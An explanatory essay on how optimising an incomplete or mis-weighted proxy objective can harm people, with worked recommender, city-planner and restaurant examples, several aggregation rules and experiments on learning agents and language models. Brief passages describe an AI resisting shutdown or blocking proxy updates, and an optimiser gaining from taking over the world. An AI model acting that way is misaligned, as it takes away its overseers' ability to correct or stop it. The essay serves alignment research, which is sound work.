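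Without diminishing returns, a trade that starts out good can stay good indefinitely. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Each unit of *x* that the AI gives up makes room for a unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. The proxy gives *x* zero weight, so the AI pushes *x* to its minimum, and this makes people better off. The true value ends at 10 if the minimum is 0 and at 110 if it is −100.

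### Neth's objections and his two replacements

Neth doubts that Theorem 2 explains why maximising a proxy goes wrong in ordinary cases. The theorem guarantees harm only when a floor is low enough, and in practice it may not be. In his example, where the cost is 2ˣ + 2ʸ and the floors are zero, whether maximising *x* does harm depends on how good things were at the start. If the world starts at (2, 2), its value rises from 4 to about 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though the compactness condition holds. If it starts at (3, 3), its value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

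The starting state (2, 2) also uses only 8 of the 20 units in the budget, so the AI can raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, which increases the total from 4 to 6. The AI then gives up all the beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes any value function with a lower limit. Suppose nothing can be worth less than 0. Then every state the resource limit allows is worth at least 0, and because the condition leaves out the floors, the set of these states extends downwards without end. The set is therefore not compact, and the condition fails. This excludes every value function on a scale from 0 to 1, including those in the simplest model of Cross and colleagues. But a lower limit does not prevent the harm. Neth replaces the value *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)), which keeps every value between 0 and 1 without changing how the states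 rank. The best state still has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, and maximising *x* still leads to the same corner.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that is best by people's true values keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes end up at their floors, so under Minimal Balance the AI never ends in a best state. He supports the condition by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A good settlement would be unlikely to leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

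Missing the best state is a mild failure, and at (2, 2) Minimal Balance holds even though maximising *x* does some good. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. By Theorem 1, the AI must then eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), where the value is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

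Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant might be an improvement, but if every paper were as insignificant as possible, no number of them would make up for the lost significance.

Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. In the recommender example, the platform starts at 16, but the best state with no diversity is worth 17.3, because the system could still divide the budget among the other three attributes. The same is true of well-being. Actual Balance therefore fails, even though maximising only revenue and engagement quality leaves the platform worse off, at 14.14. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors be worse than the starting state, and the recommender meets this weaker condition.

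Both of Neth's conditions also require less numerical information than Theorem 2. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against today's, so rescaling the values without changing their order affects neither condition. People would still have to decide how to trade one attribute for another before they could rank the states.

Because it is this general, Actual Balance does not determine the size of the harm. On Neth's squeezed scale, moving from (3, 3) to the corner lowers the value from 0.998 to 0.986. To measure such losses, he compares the final state with the best feasible state (*ideal proxy loss*) and with the starting state (*actual proxy loss*).

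| Case | Value at the start | Value at the end | Best feasible value | Actual proxy loss | Ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, from (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.14 | 20 | 1.86 | 5.86 |
| Neth's example, from (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | −0.25 | 2.40 |
| Neth's example, from (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 1.75 | 2.40 |

The ideal loss is also the most that anyone should give up to find out what people truly value and maximise that instead. For the recommender's designers, that limit is 5.86 points.

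These results support part of Armstrong's case against zero weights by giving a good reason to expect a powerful maximiser to reduce whatever its proxy omits as far as it can, at least where the omitted attributes compete for resources. Whether the result is a disaster or a modest loss depends on how low the floors are and how much people mind reaching them, and the model takes both as given.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

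If maximising revenue causes the harm, the designers might instead tell the recommender to bring revenue plus engagement quality to 10 and keep it there. If the recommender followed the path in the table, it would stop at the best state, with all four attributes at 5.

That works in a model without chance. With chance, the recommender has the same reason to make its results more predictable as the widget-making AI in Armstrong's *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. Suppose the recommender's proxy score averages 10 with either feed, but has a standard deviation of 1 with a varied feed and 0.1 with a monotonous one. If the system's loss is the square of the gap between the score and 10, switching to the monotonous feed cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.01. The gain is small, but diversity has zero weight, so losing it doesn't count against the switch.

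Armstrong compares five ways of making widgets, from conventional manufacturing to taking over the world and converting the universe to widget production. An AI designed to make as many widgets as possible has reason to choose the last one. He argues that, in general, the more unusual the values an AI aims for, the more it gains from strong control over the world, and an extremely low variance is one such value.

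Any scoring rule that makes an AI aim for exactly 15 widgets, whether or not its formula uses a square, has to peak at 15, so a spread of results around 15 scores worse on average than hitting 15 every time. A rule that is flat across a range, such as 20 to 30 widgets, should remove some of the incentive to reduce variation, because variation inside the range doesn't lower the score. But the AI would still gain by making it less likely that the number ever leaves the range. A commenter on the essay added that an AI with almost any goal has reason to worry about a rival taking over the world, and might decide to prevent this by taking over first.

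### Keeping the omitted attributes where they are

Another commenter asked why an objective should leave anything out when it could include everything and give some things a low weight. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to express everything people care about in mathematics or code. Even a proxy that includes every attribute can go wrong if it trades them off at bad rates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for ways to make an incomplete proxy safe.

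In one of them, the AI must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Its proxy is then the person's true value function with those attributes held constant, so any rise in the proxy score is an equal rise in true value. This prevents the harm but can also prevent any benefit. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units in the budget. Holding them at 7 leaves only the 2 units that revenue and engagement quality already use, so the platform's true value stays at 16. Reaching 20 would require giving up some diversity and well-being.

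It is also hard to tell an AI to leave something alone if you can't say what it is. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising large effects in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such penalties. *Relative reachability* penalises actions that make it harder for the agent to reach desirable states later, which encourages it to do things it can undo. *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent auxiliary goals and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them. Researchers hope that an action with large effects on many of these goals probably also has a large effect on what people want, so that avoiding the first kind of effect will usually avoid the second.

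Such penalties do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A strong penalty would stop the recommender from reducing diversity from 7 to 0, but it might also prevent the helpful reduction from 7 to 5. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses part of this problem by adjusting the penalty's strength as the agent acts, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Work on agents built on language models is at an earlier stage. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested such agents for side effects and have done less to train them to avoid causing them.

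### Changing the proxy over time

Instead of restricting the AI, people could give it a new proxy at regular intervals, but it might still destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if this is possible, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching the AI off at once and gaining nothing. They therefore assume an *efficient* AI, which lowers an omitted attribute only as much as its gain in the proxy requires.

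If the AI is efficient, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any rise in such a proxy is a real improvement, as long as the world stays close enough to where it was when people chose the proxy. At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so the designers' original proxy was right at that point. Their mistake was to keep it after all four attributes had reached 5, where the sensitivities are equal. To change the proxy in time, people must be able to respond quickly compared with how fast the AI changes the world, and the AI must not stop them.

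Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their strongest result by combining this remedy with the previous one. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds everything else fixed. The recommender might start with revenue and well-being, moving both to 5 and raising the total from 16 to 18. Its next proxy would contain engagement quality and diversity, and moving those to 5 would bring the total to 20. The procedure always converges on a best state if returns diminish in the way the proof requires.

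Neth objects that people who could follow this procedure would hardly need a proxy. They would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one adds to true value, but they used a proxy because these things are hard to measure. He adds that the AI would have to hold constant some attributes that nobody can measure, and that the result relies on the compactness condition he has already criticised. Using several proxies at once may help, but all of them could miss the same unmeasured attribute.

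Some of these measurements are possible, but slow. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment on several social media platforms, in which researchers re-ranked content to serve aims such as lower political polarisation. One version replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The experiment took six months, and the researchers surveyed its 9,386 participants in several waves. A recommender that can transform a platform in a week would do so long before a study like this could measure the effects.

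Developers of language models already renew their proxies in a limited way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and train the language model to score highly on it. They can repeat the process with fresh judgements of the new model's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this, using a separate "gold-standard" reward model in place of people's true preferences. The harm from optimising the proxy too hard shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and no method eliminated the harm. These results are encouraging for the idea of renewing proxies, but a simulation with a known gold standard avoids the problem that Neth considers hardest.

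### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own, more modest suggestion is that people build the best proxy they can, let the AI pursue it, and stop as soon as true value starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They have to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, but they need not measure every attribute. The method does not guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since a bad proxy might do harm from the first step.

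In the recommender example, people could stop the system late and still avoid net harm. The total peaks when the proxy score reaches 71 per cent of its maximum, and it stays above its starting value until the score reaches 99 per cent. In Neth's example from (3, 3), the value returns to its starting level when *x* reaches 4, about 94 per cent of its maximum, so people would have to stop somewhat sooner.

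But the decline may be hard to notice in time. The platform's total falls by only half a point as revenue and engagement quality rise from 5 to 6, then by nearly two points as they rise from 7 to 7.07. Someone with only a rough sense of the total could easily miss the first decline and have little time to react to the second. Neth adds that the effects on true value may come late, and that people may not know whether the AI, a hostile actor or a natural disaster caused a decline. The AI must also let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to allow shutdown is easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every state.

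Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy harder first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids for an agent to cross, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with another randomly chosen one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The proxies were wrong in many different ways, so this figure is not an estimate for proxies that leave out some of what people want. It does suggest that many imperfect proxies are safe to maximise, at least in small worlds.

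They also derived a rule that provably stops training before the true reward can fall. The rule needs a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, but nobody has to observe the true reward itself. If people set this limit cautiously, training may end while the true reward is still rising. In the recommender example, that would mean accepting a total of perhaps 18 or 19 to guarantee that training doesn't end at 14.

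Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for much more capable systems. They give conditions under which an AI that fully optimises a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But they also prove that, however little information the designers can supply, some proxy based on it, pursued with the right degree of restraint, does better than acting with no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies could turn out better than others, and it does not show how to find the right proxy or degree of restraint.

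Besides stopping a system at a particular time, developers can penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top-scoring share of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. All of these methods limit what an AI can achieve as well as the harm it can do. Marklund and colleagues therefore hope that updating the objective while the AI acts will allow more capable systems to be safe, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

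## What a 5 per cent weight buys when a fixed budget is divided

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender drove diversity to its floor because it had zero weight. Suppose the designers had scored the system 95 per cent on revenue and 5 per cent on diversity, and ignored the other two attributes. The squares of the two amounts can still add up to at most 100, so the system would settle at 9.99 for revenue and 0.53 for diversity. Diversity would stay above its floor but use only 0.28 of the 100 units in the budget.

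With other preferences, the same weight could have secured a third of the budget. Suppose an AI divides one unit of a resource between two preferences. The lesser preference has weight *w* and receives a share *x*, and the greater one has weight 1 − *w* and receives 1 − *x*. Both have *diminishing returns* of strength *r*, which means that a little more of the resource is worth *x*^−*r* per unit to a preference that already has an amount *x*. If *r* is 0, every further bit is worth the same. If *r* is 1, doubling the amount halves the value of the next bit, and if *r* is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

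The AI keeps moving the resource from one preference to the other until a little more would add equally to the score on either side:

*w* × *x*^−*r* = (1 − *w*) × (1 − *x*)^−*r*

Rearranging this gives the split:

*x* / (1 − *x*) = (*w* / (1 − *w*))^(1/*r*)

At a weight of 5 per cent, the ratio of the weights is 1 to 19. If *r* is 2, the budget is split in the square root of that ratio, about 1 to 4.4. If *r* is 0.5, it is split in the square of the ratio, 1 to 361.

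| Strength of diminishing returns (*r*) | Share at *w* = 5% | Share at *w* = 1% | Weight needed for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | over 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 0.01% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 9.1% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 24.1% | 0.0008% |

In the recommender example, *r* is 0.5, because doubling diversity uses four times as much of the budget. In the Bit Universe, *r* is 0, because every 1 in a region adds the same amount to the score. Dai asks why 5 per cent is not already close enough to 0 to cause a disaster. The answer depends on *r*, and no weight is safe for preferences of every shape. At *r* = 4, a weight of one part in 130,000 gives a preference the same share of the budget as a weight of 5 per cent at *r* = 1.

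A small share of the budget can still noticeably satisfy a preference. At *r* = 0.5, the first resources a preference receives add the most value, so 0.28 per cent of the budget provides 5.3 per cent of the value that the whole budget would.

The shares depend on the size of the budget unless both preferences have the same *r*. Suppose the greater preference has an *r* of 0 and the lesser one, still at 5 per cent, has an *r* of 2. The lesser preference then receives 0.23 units whether the budget is 1 unit or 100, so its share falls from 23 per cent to 0.23 per cent. But a preference with a small weight can receive almost all of a large budget if it has no diminishing returns. If the two values of *r* are swapped, the greater preference receives the first 4.4 units and the lesser one receives the rest, which is nothing from a budget of 1 unit and about 96 units from a budget of 100.

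### Corner solutions and the Inada condition

Economists call an optimum where one good gets nothing a *corner solution*. The AI reaches one if, after weighting, the first small share of the budget spent on the lesser preference would add less to the score than the last small share spent on the greater one.

Diminishing returns alone do not prevent a preference with a small weight from receiving nothing. Suppose the value of an amount *y* is the natural logarithm of 1 + *y*, so that a small increase is worth 1/(1 + *y*) per unit, which is never more than 1. With a budget of 10 units, the lesser preference, with weight *w*, receives 12*w* − 1 units, or nothing if that number is negative. It gets nothing at 5 per cent, starts to receive resources above 8.3 per cent, and gets only 0.2 units at 10 per cent. With a budget of 100 units, the threshold falls to just under 1 per cent, and a weight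 of 5 per cent gets 4.1 units.

The *Inada condition*, named after the economist Ken-Ichi Inada, rules out such corners. It holds if the value of an additional unit grows without limit as the amount provided falls towards zero. Any positive weight then gets a positive share, because the first small amount is worth more than what the AI gives up to provide it. The condition holds in the budget calculation whenever *r* is above zero.

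A positive share can still be too small to be useful. At *r* = 0.1, a preference with a 5 per cent weight gets less than a trillionth of the budget, while at *r* = 4 even one with a weight of a trillionth would get about a thousandth.

The condition also seems wrong for many ordinary wishes. A person dying of thirst might give up almost anything for a first cup of water, but residents who would like green street signs can live without any. An AI that used a steep curve for every wish would spend heavily on trivial ones.

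Curves with an *r* of 1 or more cause a further problem when outcomes are uncertain, because they set the value of having nothing at minus infinity. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving some preference with nothing then scores worse than any plan without that risk, however good its other results. If every plan carries this risk, they all score minus infinity and the AI has no basis for choosing between them. An *r* between 0 and 1 avoids this because the value of having nothing is finite, but a preference with a 5 per cent weight then receives less than 5 per cent of the budget.

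### Frontiers that curve inward

Returns can also increase with spending. Half the money for a bridge, for example, does not provide half the benefit. Suppose two projects share a budget and each is worth the square of its share. An even split gives each project a value of 0.25, so the weighted sum is 0.25 whatever the weights. Giving everything to the project with the greater weight always scores at least 0.5. The AI therefore gives a project nothing if its weight is 49 per cent and the whole budget if its weight is 51 per cent. The equation for the balanced split still has a solution, but that solution is now the worst division of the budget.

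On a graph with the value of one project on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. The highest score is found by sliding this line outwards to the last point where it touches the Pareto frontier. Changing the weights tilts the line. When returns diminish, the frontier bulges outwards and a small tilt moves the point of contact only slightly. If the frontier curves inwards instead, the last contact is always at an end, and it jumps to the other end once the line tilts far enough.

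The city planner could meet the same problem. Suppose the ring road saved only 6 minutes and made homes 5 decibels quieter. It would still be on the frontier, but no weights would lead the planner to choose this compromise. Below a 50 per cent weight on quiet, the planner builds the expressway, which makes homes no quieter, and just above 50 per cent switches to traffic calming, which makes them 8 decibels quieter.

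A lottery or a rota can sometimes fill the gap. A draw with a three-in-eight chance of the expressway and a five-in-eight chance of traffic calming gives an average of 7 minutes and 5 decibels, which beats the ring road. But if the city builds only one plan, residents get either the expressway or traffic calming, not the average. When a choice recurs, such as how a person spends her evenings, alternating between two extremes can deliver the average in practice.

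### Smooth minimums

A weighted sum is sometimes the right rule even if it gives the whole budget to one goal. Armstrong is willing to add up his concerns for reducing existential risk and reducing poverty, and to work only on whichever offers the most benefit. But he would complain if he never again acted generously or never again read an interesting book, so for these he prefers a smooth minimum.

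The following plans for such a person's life, with invented scores from 0 to 1, show how the alternatives differ.

| Rule | All giving (reading 0, generosity 1) | A book a year (0.05, 0.94) | A book a month (0.30, 0.60) | A book a week (0.40, 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Plain minimum | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Smooth minimum, *α* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
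| Smooth minimum, *α* = 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Product | 0 | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.168 |
| Weighted product, reading 5 : generosity 95 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Sum, 50:50, with a floor of 0.25 for reading | not allowed | not allowed | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Maximising the sum leads to a life without books, even at equal weights. Maximising the minimum leads to a book a week, although moving there from a book a month lowers generosity by 0.18 and raises reading by only 0.10.

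A smooth minimum lies between them. For two preferences with scores *a* and *b*, one version is

(*a* × *e*^−*αa* + *b* × *e*^−*αb*) / (*e*^−*αa* + *e*^−*αb*)

The number *α* sets how much more the lower score counts. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a soft objective of this kind, which approaches the minimum as *α* grows and the ordinary average as *α* shrinks. Armstrong's formula sets *α* to 1 and also multiplies each preference's term by a weight.

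A rule close to the minimum spends most of the budget on the preference that is hardest to satisfy. Suppose a unit of resources raises the satisfaction of one preference by 1 and of another by only 0.01. The plain minimum spends 99 per cent of the budget on the difficult preference and leaves both at about 0.01. A gentle smooth minimum avoids this but brings back the corner solution. At *α* = 1, it gives the difficult preference nothing, because the first small amount of resources spent on it adds only limited value.

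The formula has a stranger fault at higher values of *α*. If reading is stuck at 0 and generosity is at 1, the score at *α* = 5 is 0.007. If generosity then falls to 0.26, the score rises to 0.056, because generosity now has more weight in the average. A maximiser would therefore have a reason to destroy most of what the person had, without improving anything else she wanted. Armstrong's setting of *α* = 1 avoids this when preferences are measured from 0 to 1. Measuring them from 0 to 5 would bring the fault back, because multiplying every score by 5 has the same effect on the weights as multiplying *α* by 5.

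Another version of the smooth minimum adds −*e*^−*αa* and −*e*^−*αb*. Its score rises whenever either preference is better satisfied, so a maximiser never gains by making one worse off without improving the other. It can still give one preference nothing, because the first small share of the budget adds only a finite amount of value per unit.

### Products and geometric averages

Multiplying the scores rules out zeros more firmly, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining. Two parties choose the agreement that maximises

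(*a* − *d*ₐ) × (*b* − *d*ᵦ)

where *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are what each would get without an agreement. With both set to zero, the product in the table chooses a book a month.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, treats Nash's rule as one case of geometric averaging. A weighted geometric average raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so two scores *a* and *b* with weights *w* and 1 − *w* give *a*^*w* × *b*^(1 − *w*). Garrabrant motivates the rule by imagining a person who does not know which member of a group she will be. She uses a geometric average over who she might be and an ordinary average over what might happen in the world.

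Maximising this product gives the same answer as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. If each preference's satisfaction is proportional to its share of the budget, the result is the *r* = 1 row of the budget table, where a preference with a weight of 5 per cent receives exactly 5 per cent of the budget. The rule also works on the inward-curving frontier of the two projects, where it again gives the lesser project a share equal to its weight. It would choose the planner's altered ring road whenever the weight on quiet is above zero and below about 46 per cent.

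Changing a scale's units doesn't affect these choices. Recording noise in half-decibels, for example, multiplies every plan's score by the same number. But moving a scale's zero can change which plan has the highest product, though it doesn't change which has the highest weighted sum. In the budget with a 5 per cent weight, suppose someone moves the lesser preference's zero down by 5.3 per cent of its range, so that having no resources scores 0.053. The preference then receives nothing under the product rule. If the zero is instead moved up, so that any share below 20 per cent counts as zero or worse, the preference receives 24 per cent.

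Where the zero is set can matter a great deal. In the example suggested by Wentworth's objection, pleasure runs from −990 to +10 and preference satisfaction from 0 to 10. If the zero for pleasure is set at −990, everyday pleasures all score between 990 and 1,000, so the differences between them hardly affect the product. An AI that weighted the two equally would then let pleasure fall from +10 to nearly −490 to raise preference satisfaction from 5 to 10.

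In bargaining, the zero point is what each party gets if talks fail. An AI arranging one person's future has no such outcome to use, because that person's conflicting wishes do not hold talks that could fail. When the parties are separate people, zero could be set at the life each has now, but this would favour whoever is already well off. If some preference cannot rise above zero under any option, every option scores zero and the rule gives no guidance.

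Nash's rule also conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose only two outcomes are possible. One gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, and the other gives the reverse. The product of their scores is zero either way, but a coin toss between the outcomes gives each person an expected score of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The rule therefore ranks the toss above both outcomes, which an agent maximising the expected value of a single value function would never do. Once the coin has landed, the product is zero again, so the rule would rank another toss above the result unless Alice and Bob were bound by it. Garrabrant's reasoning suggests the reply that a fair chance is itself worth something to people who must share a decision.

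Side payments can make the product unnecessary. If Alice and Bob can transfer benefits at a fixed rate, they can choose the option with the largest total benefit and then divide that total between them. This works for money, but it is harder to see how a life full of generosity could compensate the part of a person that wanted to read.

### Guaranteed floors

A floor is a simpler protection. The AI maximises the ordinary weighted sum *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*, but only among options where *a* is at least some minimum *m*. In the budget with *r* = 0, a 5 per cent weight secures nothing, but a floor of 5 per cent of the budget secures that 5 per cent. The weight then affects the result only if it passes 50 per cent.

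The outcome then depends on the size of the floor, as it depended before on the size of the weight. A floor on satisfaction can take up a large share of the budget. For the difficult preference, which gains only 0.01 per unit, a floor of 0.005 takes half the budget, however much the other preference loses. A floor of 0.02 is impossible to meet. Even floors on resources become impossible to meet when there are too many, since 21 preferences cannot each get 5 per cent of the budget.

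Floors also give the AI no reason to do better than the minimum. If the weighted sum would otherwise have left a preference at zero, the preference usually ends up exactly at its floor. For example, a floor set at survival would secure nothing beyond survival. If the outcome is uncertain, someone has to decide how large a risk of falling below the floor is acceptable, because an AI that tolerated no risk might be unable to act.

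### Tests on learning agents

In 2023, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas reported experiments that trained simple agents in small grid worlds using *soft maximin* rules, which come close to maximising the worst-satisfied objective without ignoring the others. Their most successful rule transforms each objective's score before adding the results. A gain of *X* counts as the logarithm of 1 + *X*, while losses count on an exponential scale, so a gain of 3 counts as about 1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19.

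In one task, an agent moved between a source of food and a source of drink, and each ran down while the agent collected the other. An agent that added the two rewards settled on one resource to avoid the penalty for moving. The agents with soft maximin rules went back and forth. The researchers then added gold, which did not run down. When gold was worth 16 times as much per step as in the basic version, their agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it and gave up a little food and drink. An agent using an older rule, which adds up terms of the form −*e*^−*X*, spent only 40. Further gains soon counted for almost nothing under that rule, so the agent passed up a large benefit to avoid small losses.

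In another task, an agent delivered bottles and could drop one on the way. The researchers compared their rule with a threshold rule, which first brings a safety objective up to a set level and only then pursues speed. In some runs, the threshold agent's deliveries stopped improving around the 2,000th of 5,000 practice episodes and recovered only around the 4,000th, probably because its random exploration made every way of finishing the task look too risky. Both agents ended up equally good at the task, and the threshold rule did better in a puzzle about pushing a box. The experiments support using balancing rules to avoid corners, but they don't support using one rule for every task.

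*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on pairs of rewards such as harmlessness and length. Two existing training methods struggled to balance the rewards. With the smallest model, the paper's own method scored higher than either of them on both rewards. The existing methods had therefore not reached the Pareto frontier, so better weights alone might not have closed the gap.

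Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would balance objectives without further training. In one test, the model had to divide up to 10 units between two objectives at each of 100 steps. The objectives started with totals of 110 and 120. The reward for each was logarithmic, so the same 10 units earned less as that objective's total grew, and a further penalty grew with the gap between the totals. The model saw all the rewards separately and the full history of its choices.

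Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both tended to end up serving only one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units 5:5 at the fourth step, then 6:4, 7:3, 8:2 and 9:1. From the eleventh step it gave all 10 units to the first objective, and it was still doing so at the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units added about 0.9 to the reward. On the neglected objective, they would have added about 6.3 and reduced the imbalance penalty from 460 to 450. Over the whole run, the model collected about 254 points of logarithmic reward, compared with about 337 for an even final balance.

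An explicit hint that balance was necessary improved the results but did not prevent every collapse. With the hint, GPT-4o mini began with a 5:5 split but was giving everything to the second objective by the sixth step. In a better run, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5:5 and 6:4, which left the totals at 659 and 571.

The models also failed at some tasks where too much of a quantity was harmful. Pihlakas and Kuriakose asked them to keep one or two quantities near a target of 100 despite random changes, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. In one run with two, GPT-4o mini kept the first near its target but added ever larger amounts to the second, which finished almost 11,000 above target.

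These runs resemble corner solutions, but a model could produce them without maximising a weighted sum. The steady slide from 5:5 to 10:0 could also come from a language model's tendency to continue patterns in its own earlier output. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer both explanations and do not claim to have found the mechanism. They ran each test only ten times per model. Much stronger models have since replaced the two they used, so such collapses may now be rarer. They suggest training language models on rewards with diminishing returns or fixed targets, so that balancing the objectives would earn the highest score. In their own tests, though, the rewards already favoured balance, and the models had this information at every step.

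## A restaurant agent that values everything but trades it off wrongly

In an example from Cross and colleagues, a restaurant's owners put an AI agent in charge of the kitchen. The agent buys ingredients out of a fixed budget and prepares the meals. It values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for each. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Unlike the recommender, which gave diversity and well-being zero weight, this agent has an objective that leaves nothing out. The agent may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

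In their model, developers align an agent once and then release it. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an essay on the same kind of model, explains that this matters now because developers align current systems with one-time methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, then deploy them without realigning them. In the restaurant example, the developers can guarantee only a trade-off proxy, whose score rises whenever one attribute improves and the other stays the same.

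### The worst point on the frontier

Cross and colleagues call a proxy *η-catastrophic* (η is the Greek letter eta) if optimising it ever more powerfully brings the expected value of the outcome, as people judge it, down to η or below. The definition requires this wherever the agent starts and however it searches. The number η can be anything from the lowest value of any state up to, but not including, the highest. If η is the lowest value, the proxy is simply *catastrophic*. The term η-catastrophic also covers mild failures, since a proxy that leaves people with 99 per cent of the best possible value is η-catastrophic for an η of 99 per cent of that value.

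Their Theorem 6.1 applies when no attribute can rise or fall without limit. An η-catastrophic trade-off proxy then exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people. So the worst long-run outcome that any trade-off proxy can lead to is the point on the frontier that people value least.

An agent whose score rises with both attributes always chooses a plan on the frontier. It is harder to show that any plan there can be its favourite. Take the plan with the most meals and no satisfaction. No feasible plan has more of one attribute than this plan without having less of the other, so the area above and to the right of it on a graph is empty. Cross and colleagues draw a downward-sloping curve through the plan, close enough to the empty area that every other feasible plan lies below the curve. They then build a value function that increases with both attributes,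 scores all points on the curve equally and scores everything beyond it higher. Under this function, the plan with no satisfaction scores higher than every other feasible plan.

The guarantee is still useful. An agent with a trade-off proxy will add a free herb that makes the food taste better, while one that counts only meals has no reason to. If unhappy customers stay away, as a platform's miserable users might, even the worst point on the frontier may be well above zero satisfaction.

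### Swapped weights on two frontiers

Let *a* be satisfaction and *b* the number of meals, each on a scale from 0, the least the restaurant can get away with, to 1, the most it can achieve. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent maximises *a* + 2*b*. How much value people lose depends on the shape of the frontier.

If *a*² + *b*² can be at most 1, the frontier is a quarter circle. People would choose 0.89 for satisfaction and 0.45 for meals, which is worth 2.24 to them. The agent chooses the reverse, which is worth 1.79 to them, or 80 per cent of the best possible value. If *a* + *b* can be at most 1, the frontier is a straight line. People would put everything into satisfaction, which is worth 2 to them. The agent puts everything into meals, which is worth 1 to them, or 50 per cent of the best possible value.

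The next table repeats the calculation for other weights. People's own weights are 67 per cent on satisfaction and 33 per cent on meals.

| Agent's weights (satisfaction : meals) | Share of best value, quarter circle | Share of best value, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 95 : 5 | 92% | 100% |
| 67 : 33 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 : 40 | 99% | 100% |
| 50 : 50 | 95% | anything from 50% to 100% |
| 33 : 67 | 80% | 50% |
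| 5 : 95 | 49% | 50% |
| 0 : 100 | 45% | 50% |

On the quarter circle, small errors in the weights cause very little loss, and the loss grows gradually as the errors grow. Returns do not diminish on the straight line, so the result there depends only on which attribute the agent weights more heavily.

Theorem 6.1 covers many scores besides weighted sums, so it does not show that Armstrong's mix, which is a weighted sum, would drive satisfaction to zero. On the quarter circle, any fixed positive weight on satisfaction secures at least a little of it. A score of *b* + *a*²/4 also rises with both attributes, but the first small improvements in satisfaction add almost nothing to it, so the agent serves as many meals as it can and lets satisfaction fall to zero. The theorem is more relevant to trained systems, because a neural network need not learn a weighted sum.

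### A rhombus with the worst state on its frontier

A trade-off proxy can lead to the worst feasible state, but only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape. According to Corollary 6.1, the set must contain a state that is incomparable with every other, meaning that no other feasible state is at least as good on every attribute or at least as bad on every attribute. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus whose top-left and bottom-right corners are such states. The following version uses invented numbers, with meals on the horizontal axis and satisfaction on the vertical.

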